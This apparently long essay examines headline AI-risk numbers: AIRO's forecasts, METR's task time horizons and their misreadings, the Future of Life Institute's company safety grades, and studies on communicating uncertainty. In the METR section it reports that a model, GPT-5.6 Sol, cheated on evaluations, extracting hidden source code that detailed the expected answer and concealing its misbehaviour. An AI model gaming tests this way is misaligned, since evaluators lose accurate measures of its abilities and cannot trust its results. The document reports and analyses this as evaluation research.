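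The press appears to have largely ignored AIRO, even though it launched during the uproar over Hubinger's estimate. Harford's column is an exception, and he used the figures carefully. He described the catastrophe as AI "killing a billion-ish people" and dated each probability, putting the risk at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

The second figure doesn't match the 6 per cent in the launch announcement. It may be a slip, or a weekly update may have lowered the figure, since Harford wrote about two weeks after Hubinger's post. If an update did lower it, the estimated risk fell by at least a sixth in a fortnight or less, and Harford's readers could not tell whether the cause was news, noise or a new model.

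Harford doubts that even an accurate probability would help much. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of an AI catastrophe was exactly 6 per cent would still have to work out what kind of catastrophe to prepare for.

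The human panel's figures have also begun to circulate. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a public website, lists the experts' 5 per cent by 2100 under "p(doom)", next to a survey figure of 10 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The site describes both events correctly and warns that p(doom) is not a rigorous measure, but putting both figures under one label still encourages readers to compare them.

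The institute defines its own forecasts carefully, but it made a similar mistake in its launch announcement. The announcement begins by contrasting the experts' 0.3 and 2 per cent with a 25 per cent chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure covered far more than extinction.

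## METR's time horizon: a measured number taken for a forecast

AIRO's probabilities are AI models' opinions about the future, whereas the number published by METR, a research non-profit, comes from tests. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor a date. But METR also plots time horizons against models' release dates, and the line rises so steadily that people have used it to forecast superhuman AI and to argue for slowing AI development.

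### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR publishes its measurements and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds. One of the longer ones, described in a review on emptysqua.re, is speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

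METR first pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report that the set has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. METR had no valid timing for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

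Each AI model then attempts every task six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50 per cent the left side is zero, so the horizon is:

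t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁶, or 64, minutes, and the curve gives these chances of success on tasks of other lengths.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 23% |

The same model's 80 per cent horizon is about 13 minutes, so a journalist could correctly report its time horizon as either "an hour" or "13 minutes". If a later version had α = 4.2, its 50 per cent horizon would double to 128 minutes, but its success rate on 16-minute tasks would rise only from 77 to 86 per cent.

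The curve also smooths over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The readings, and where the tasks ran out

When METR published its first graph in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours.

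In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and compared estimates from the old and new versions (METR 2026). The long-run doubling time for time horizons stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Much of the difference could be chance, since the 95 per cent interval around the old figure ran from 129 to 211 days. But someone comparing the two announcements might have thought that AI progress had suddenly sped up, just as readers of the Living Planet Index mistook a recalculation for two years' loss of wildlife.

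Readings for individual models are much less certain than the trend, and they became less certain as the models improved.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
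| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR gave three estimates of the model's time horizon and did not consider any of them robust. The interval for one estimate extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

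METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

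The models did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving on open-ended tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

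### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

The hours on METR's graph measure how long tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task within half an hour. Many people nevertheless take the horizon for the length of time a model can work alone. An AI-generated article credited to Smith and an "AI Research Desk", for example, described it as how long a model "can operate autonomously" before it needs help.

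Others mistake the time horizon for the longest task a model can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it this way, although the same page then lists the steps of METR's calculation. But the model in the worked example sometimes completes a four-hour task and sometimes fails a four-minute one.

A more serious mistake is to forget that the tasks are mostly software. Marcus pointed out in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the original paper made no claim about tasks in general, but that posts about it on social media did. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour software horizon might therefore manage only three to eight minutes of clicking through a website. Kwa put Claude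 Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace someone for a working day. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would be faster. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. 50 per cent is also a poor success rate for an employee. If a day's work consisted of eight one-hour tasks, and a model had an independent 50 per cent chance at each, it would complete all eight on one day in 256. Someone would have to find and repair the failures on the other days. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate, because a more capable model will probably fail in more complex ways.

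Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" every seven months. Only the time horizon doubles, and a model's success rate on a given task may rise by just a few percentage points, as the worked example shows.

The horizon doesn't measure danger either. A model that can do a day's programming might use that skill to fix a hospital's software or to break into it, and its horizon would be the same. Judging risk requires much more evidence, as METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend because it didn't trust the horizon. It considered the model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour separately.

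### "The most misunderstood graph in AI"

In February 2026, Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review wrote about these mistakes in *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, which METR's staff recommended as "particularly nuanced". The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways. A METR researcher also doubted that people would repeat the group's caveats when they retold its findings, which experiments can test.

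AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a short summary of the article on a news site, supports that doubt. It criticises the media for ignoring the footnotes, but wrongly describes METR's most famous output as a bar chart of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve.

Some journalists kept the caveats. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explained that the horizon does not measure how long a model can run continuously or how well it performs in general, and reported how much the result depended on how METR scored cheating.

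In a January note, Kwa listed claims that the graph could not support. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. A month later, Coast FM reported that METR's latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". METR had just published its estimate for Opus 4.6, which was initially about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a statistical mistake affecting its measurements, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the figure is now about 12 hours. The 2.5-hour correction was small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but it was three times the horizon of the best model a year earlier.

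The graph has been influential. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls it "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI's abilities. Nguyen and Fithian note that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip. They credit it with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown before that idea reached America's front pages in the summer of 2026. The campaign's supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Nguyen and Fithian also presume that the graph persuaded people to invest in AI, but give no evidence.

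### How well has the line predicted the future?

When it launched the measure, METR encouraged people to extrapolate from it. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) predicted that if the trend continued for two to four more years, AI agents would be able to do many week-long tasks.

Going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about 5.6 doublings. At seven months each, that is more than three years, which would have put the week-long horizon in mid-2028. At four months each, it is less than two years. If The Information's account is right, models reached that horizon in about 20 months, so the seven-month doubling time gave a date about 18 months too late.

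Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January she predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was noisy and she didn't take it literally, but she sensibly changed her forecast because the increase was so large for two and a half months.

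Longer extrapolations depend heavily on assumptions that the data can't settle. Kwa points to a model of AI timelines by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter describes how much harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter alone moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050. It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean, since people rarely work on anything for that long without talking to colleagues, and none of the tasks behind the graph involved talking to a person.

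The most serious challenge to the forecasts comes from data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these data with extrapolated horizons. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours from the trend. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

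Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index because METR had no reliable readings for the newest models, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 133. The comparison is strong evidence against reading the graph as a forecast of ordinary work, but much weaker evidence on whether METR measured its own tasks correctly.

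### Tidy tasks and a few timed people

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, criticises METR's tasks. METR's researchers had scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. In the original results, no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the main finding, and that it would have attracted far less attention.

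METR accepts much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that AI agents did worse on messier ones, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of leaving it to an automatic scorer. Its main defence is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. This is a good defence of the graph's slope, but it doesn't justify quoting "12 hours" as a fact about AI at work.

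Even the slope may be steeper for tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train models on them. Kwa says of METR's own tasks that companies can use anything with an automatic score as training material. This is Goodhart's law again, so the horizon could grow faster than models' usefulness. In November, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

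Critics have also objected to the human timings. METR ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and most of the longest tasks have no proper timings. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the graph with these uncertainties included. Taking account of failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

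This matches METR's own defence, which is that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so a twofold or threefold error hardly affects the slope. The slope could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short and the trend too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different flaw. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the graph. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) goes further, arguing that no existing measure of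 AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can tell from a graph that capability itself is growing exponentially.

### What METR got right

Two outside teams could find these problems because METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced the graph and built an alternative that predicted models' results better. They still found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty across the task set as a whole. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, then rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's line. The minutes are debatable, but the ranking of models and the general shape of the trend are not artifacts of METR's formula.

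The time horizon also tracked progress, as an indicator should, while the tasks were still hard enough. Models became much better at programming, and their horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for Opus 4.5. When the measurement began to fail, METR posted a warning beside the graph and declined to endorse a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The publishers of the two clocks could not do the same, because they would have no way of knowing that a clock had stopped working.

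### A new candidate: "AI has doubled the pace of AI progress"

METR may already have produced the next headline figure. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data from Anthropic. EconoTimes put the main result, a 1.9-fold acceleration, in its headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR calculated this by comparing the recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks AI's help with the research probably caused much of the increase, but it cited no decisive evidence, and its broader estimate is very uncertain.

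The 1.9 is a ratio of two rates of improvement on an index of benchmark scores. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, they would now be gaining 19. It doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable, or that AI does half the research. The ratio also depends on every point of the index being worth the same, which Lewis disputes.

Newsroom America has already described the study as "claiming AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two". This keeps the "might", but it leaves out the well-specified tasks and merges the measured speed-up with METR's judgement about its cause. Newsroom America also wrote, as Faisal did, that METR's original graph showed a doubling every four months, but the figure in 2025 was seven months.

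Outsiders can't check this number the way they checked the time horizon. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the assessment. He calls this irresponsible for a company that says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress.

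## Letter grades for AI companies: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly AI companies behave, whereas METR measures what their models can do. In the latest edition, published in July, none of the nine companies got higher than a C+. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Much like WWF, it wants journalists and politicians to notice a simple result and hopes they will then support its cause.

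### From 37 indicators to one letter

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The last column gives the grades of Anthropic, which came first overall.

| Domain | Indicators | One example | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Military use of the company's AI | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B- |
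| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling future AI | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model | B+ |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. Staff also sent each company 35 questions, and five of the nine replied. In June they gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the youth campaign group Encode.

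The experts grade the domains they know best and choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts their letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0, a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, averages the six domains with equal weight, and converts the result back into a letter.

The published scores show that the institute rounds grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 missed a B- by 0.04, so slightly more generous marking would have changed the finding, featured in many headlines, that no company scored above a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 fell just short of a C+, and the report lists it as a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

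### Four sets of grades

The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The institute published its second, *AI Safety Index* (2025), in July 2025 and its third, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), that December.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
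| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in grades between editions mean little, because the indicators and the panel have also changed. The first edition had 42 indicators, and only four of its seven experts were still on the panel in 2026. xAI's fall from D to F is more informative, because its grades dropped in four of the six domains.

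The letters barely show the institute's most important finding of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall score slipped only from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, while Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Perhaps the reviewers thought that more detailed frameworks made up for the lost promises, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell.

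### How a C made up for a zero

The Future of Life Institute published exact domain scores in 2024, so readers can recalculate the grades. That year xAI got a D- and Meta an F.

| | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1.50 |
| Current harms | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Existential safety strategy | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.57 | 0.80 |
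| Transparency and communication | 2.23 | 0 |
| **Equal weights** | **0.75 (D-)** | **0.67 (F)** |
| Risk assessment counted twice | 0.64 (F) | 0.79 (D-) |
| Communication left out | 0.45 (F) | 0.80 (D-) |

(The institute printed 0.65 for Meta, slightly below the average of its domain scores. Both are an F.)

xAI got zero for risk assessment because it had published no substantive tests of its model before release. When the institute asked whether it had a safety team, the answer was "Not yet but interviews starting". But reviewers praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety, and its C for communication contributed half of all its points. Under either of the other weightings, the two companies swap grades.

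An average has no automatic fail, so a company can make up for untested models with good public statements. In a driving test, a learner who runs a red light fails, however well they park.

The institute also took "one grade step" off the communication mark of companies that didn't engage with its questionnaire. A step seems to be a whole letter, because elsewhere the institute treats a third of a step as a third of a point. If so, xAI would have scored 0.58 overall, an F, had it ignored the questionnaire.

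The weights also affect grades at the top of the table. Anthropic's C+ in 2026 would have been a B- without the existential safety domain, and a C if that domain had counted for half the total. Equal weighting is itself a judgement that having a plan to control superintelligence matters as much as sharing information.

### What the grades leave out

The index mainly measures what companies do and disclose, but the danger their products pose also depends on what those products can do. Anthropic got the best grade, but its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. DeepSeek got an F, although it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April. Someone worried about cyberattacks could reasonably fear Anthropic's product more than DeepSeek's.

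The current harms domain includes tests of models, but another index with a similar name consists entirely of such tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced that index on 1 December as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Because the two indexes measure different things, a company could lead one and trail in the other.

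Letter grades are hard to misquote, and many headlines reported them correctly, including Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Others left out the grades and led with the companies' retreat from earlier promises, which was more useful to readers. Examples are Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

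Most of the mistakes are about what the companies were graded on. The institute's list of press coverage for 2024 includes a TIME headline about which AI companies are the "Safest—and Least Safe". *AI safety alert*, a United Nations University blog post, called the same grades a "crucial safety test", as if the products had been tested.

*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, then contrasts this with reports linking its technology to a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. The panel had criticised Anthropic over the same reports. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from calling a company "safest" because it received the highest of nine poor grades.

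Fortune ran Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) under a headline about bad grades for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI on "an existential safety index". All three got an F for existential safety, but that is one of the index's six domains, and each got a D overall. The headline of the Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) also exaggerated, by leaving out "emerging" from the phrase "emerging global standards", which the article quoted. The omission implied that the world had already agreed on a standard.

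### Have the grades changed how companies behave?

More leading companies now answer the institute's questionnaire, which is their clearest response to the index. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu answered the specific questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. By 2026 all four were submitting responses, along with Z.ai, but xAI had stopped. The institute publishes the answers in full, so the index has at least produced some new information.

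There is much less evidence that the index has made companies safer. Three companies had published safety frameworks by the first edition, and five had by the fourth. But every company in the first edition had already promised a framework at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and American and European legal deadlines were approaching in 2026. The Future of Life Institute mentions those deadlines and doesn't credit its own index with the change.

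However, four of the companies that answered the questionnaire weakened their promises to pause even though they knew the institute would grade them. xAI said in 2024 that it was about to interview people for a safety team, but the 2026 report found no evidence of a meaningful one. Competition with other developers seems to have influenced these companies more than fear of a bad grade did.

A study like Kelley and Simmons' work on trafficking ratings would be very weak for AI companies, because there are only nine leading developers and the institute grades nearly all of them.

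Like the trafficking ratings, the index has the advantage of identifying someone who can act. The institute recommends, for example, that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. This recommendation is a better guide to action than the C grade, because OpenAI could follow it before the next edition and a reader could check whether it had.

### A campaigner as examiner

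The institute openly advertises its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation on the web page for its December 2025 press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Its president is Max Tegmark, who overstated the AI Impacts survey results in TIME. Critics can fairly ask whether the institute should be grading companies it wants to restrain.

The institute defends the index by saying that independent experts assign the grades. This is a real safeguard, but the institute still chooses the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the experts. Two of the indicators are hard to defend. One records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. These indicators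 probably have little effect on the grades, but by including them the institute counts cooperation with a campaigner as a form of safety. It would lose little by dropping them.

The grades show no obvious sign of favouritism. The American Bazaar notes that Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute, yet his company xAI has never scored above a D. Anthropic's lead is harder to interpret, because the company may be more careful than its rivals or the panel may prefer a company that shares its worries about extinction. Some of the lead has a documented basis, since Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its model's standing instructions and a specification of how the model should behave.

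The evidence behind the grades is public, but outsiders can't recalculate them as they can the Living Planet Index. Without each expert's marks, they also can't check how far the experts disagreed or whether one severe marker lowered a grade.

### Do good documents earn good grades?

The institute relies mainly on public documents, has to assume that official company reports are true, and admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, it doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely reveal this. DeepSeek and Mistral may therefore do more for safety than their grades reflect. A defender of the index would answer that the public can't rely on precautions it knows nothing about. That is a good reason to lower a company's grade for secrecy, but not to say the company has been proven dangerous.

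More seriously, companies can write a policy to improve their grade and then ignore it, as Goodhart's law would predict. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". In 2026 some companies without a safety framework got extra credit for signing voluntary commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as generic.

The panel tries to check whether companies follow their own policies. Meta's written whistleblowing rules scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The check works only when a lawsuit, a leak or a journalist exposes what happened, so a company that breaks its rules in secret will keep its grade.

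### An absolute scale that may be moving

The institute tells its experts to grade companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. For risk assessment in 2024, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks from a company's systems, and a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. Fixed standards are the right choice for a safety index, because on a relative scale the best company could get an A even if its safety practices were poor.

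In practice, the experts can hardly avoid comparing companies. In 2024 the institute chose indicators that revealed differences between them, and it colour-coded some of the evidence to show who did better or worse. It also told the experts that it would later raise the grades of xAI and Zhipu by a third of a step because they were smaller companies, but then decided not to. The institute writes that this decision did not affect the ranking, but on the published scores, an extra third of a point would have lifted Zhipu from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32.

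It is also unclear whether the standards stay fixed as AI improves. If they do, a company can keep its C+ while its models become much more capable and could cause much more harm. If the experts demand more precautions for more capable models, a company can improve its safety work every year and still get the same grade. Anthropic has had three C+ grades in a row, and the letters don't show which of these has happened.

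## Which safeguards work, and what a guarded AI risk figure would look like

A safeguard is anything a publisher adds to a headline figure or its release to prevent misreading or misuse. WWF uses footnotes, METR puts a warning beside its graph, and the Future of Life Institute has outside experts decide the grades. Psychologists have tested similar safeguards on unemployment figures, climate forecasts and hurricane maps. Several worked, but the best known, the cone on hurricane maps, caused misreadings of its own.

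### Does a range make people trust a number less?

Publishers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting the number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a trial on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

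In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop with the range could easily be chance, but the drop with the vague sentence could not.

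The table pools the results of all four experiments and gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Safeguard | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| "Could be higher or lower" | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The BBC trial ran on 15 October 2019 in a live article about unemployment. Each reader saw one of three versions of the rate, chosen at random: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A short survey was answered by 1,531 of them. Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference to any of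 these ratings. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a study of 10,519 people, in which giving a range with Covid-19 figures slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

In the third experiment, a range printed beside a central figure did not noticeably reduce trust, but a range alone or a "±" sign did.

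These results are encouraging for AI risk figures, but they may not hold when the uncertainty is much larger. The unemployment range extends only about 5 per cent either side of the estimate, whereas the sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study began with estimates 250 times apart. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. Readers who see a range around an AI risk figure may therefore think the number is a little uncertain and miss how widely the experts disagree. The trust measured in these experiments also doesn't show understanding, because people can trust a number they have misunderstood.

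### "Very likely", with and without numbers

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability intended in each.

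Some volunteers had no help, others could click to open the table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the words in the sentence. The share of estimates outside the official definition was 53 per cent without numbers in the text and 41 per cent with them. The table on its own helped only a little, a weakness it shared with WWF's footnotes.

People's errors were mostly towards 50 per cent. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 per cent when the phrase appeared without numbers and 17 per cent when numbers accompanied it. If an official called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a risk of perhaps 1 per cent, many listeners might think the risk was about one in three. Vague words, often chosen to avoid alarming people, can therefore make a small risk sound more alarming than the number would.

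The larger follow-up study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) writes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample again read the words as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and that adding numbers helped. According to his university, Fordham, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, and numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports unanimous criticism in the research of using words alone.

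Budescu and colleagues also found that describing an event vaguely distorts how people interpret its probability. Volunteers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences may have contributed, but the researchers sensibly advise authors to define an event precisely before putting a probability on it, and few p(doom) figures come with such a definition.

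### How people misread the hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center used to show the expected path of a storm's centre as a thin line on its maps. Experts kept telling the public not to rely on the line, because storms often stray from it. In 2002 the agency surrounded the line with a cone that widens further into the forecast.

Forecasters size the hurricane "cone of uncertainty" to contain about two-thirds of a storm's likely positions, based on their errors over the previous five years (Henson, *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, 2026), so the storm's centre should fall outside it about a third of the time. But according to the University of Miami's *Cone of uncertainty graphic to feature more information* (2024), nearly half of the more than 2,800 Floridians surveyed thought the cone showed every possible path. Some believed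 they would be safer just outside it, and others believed there was no risk there at all.

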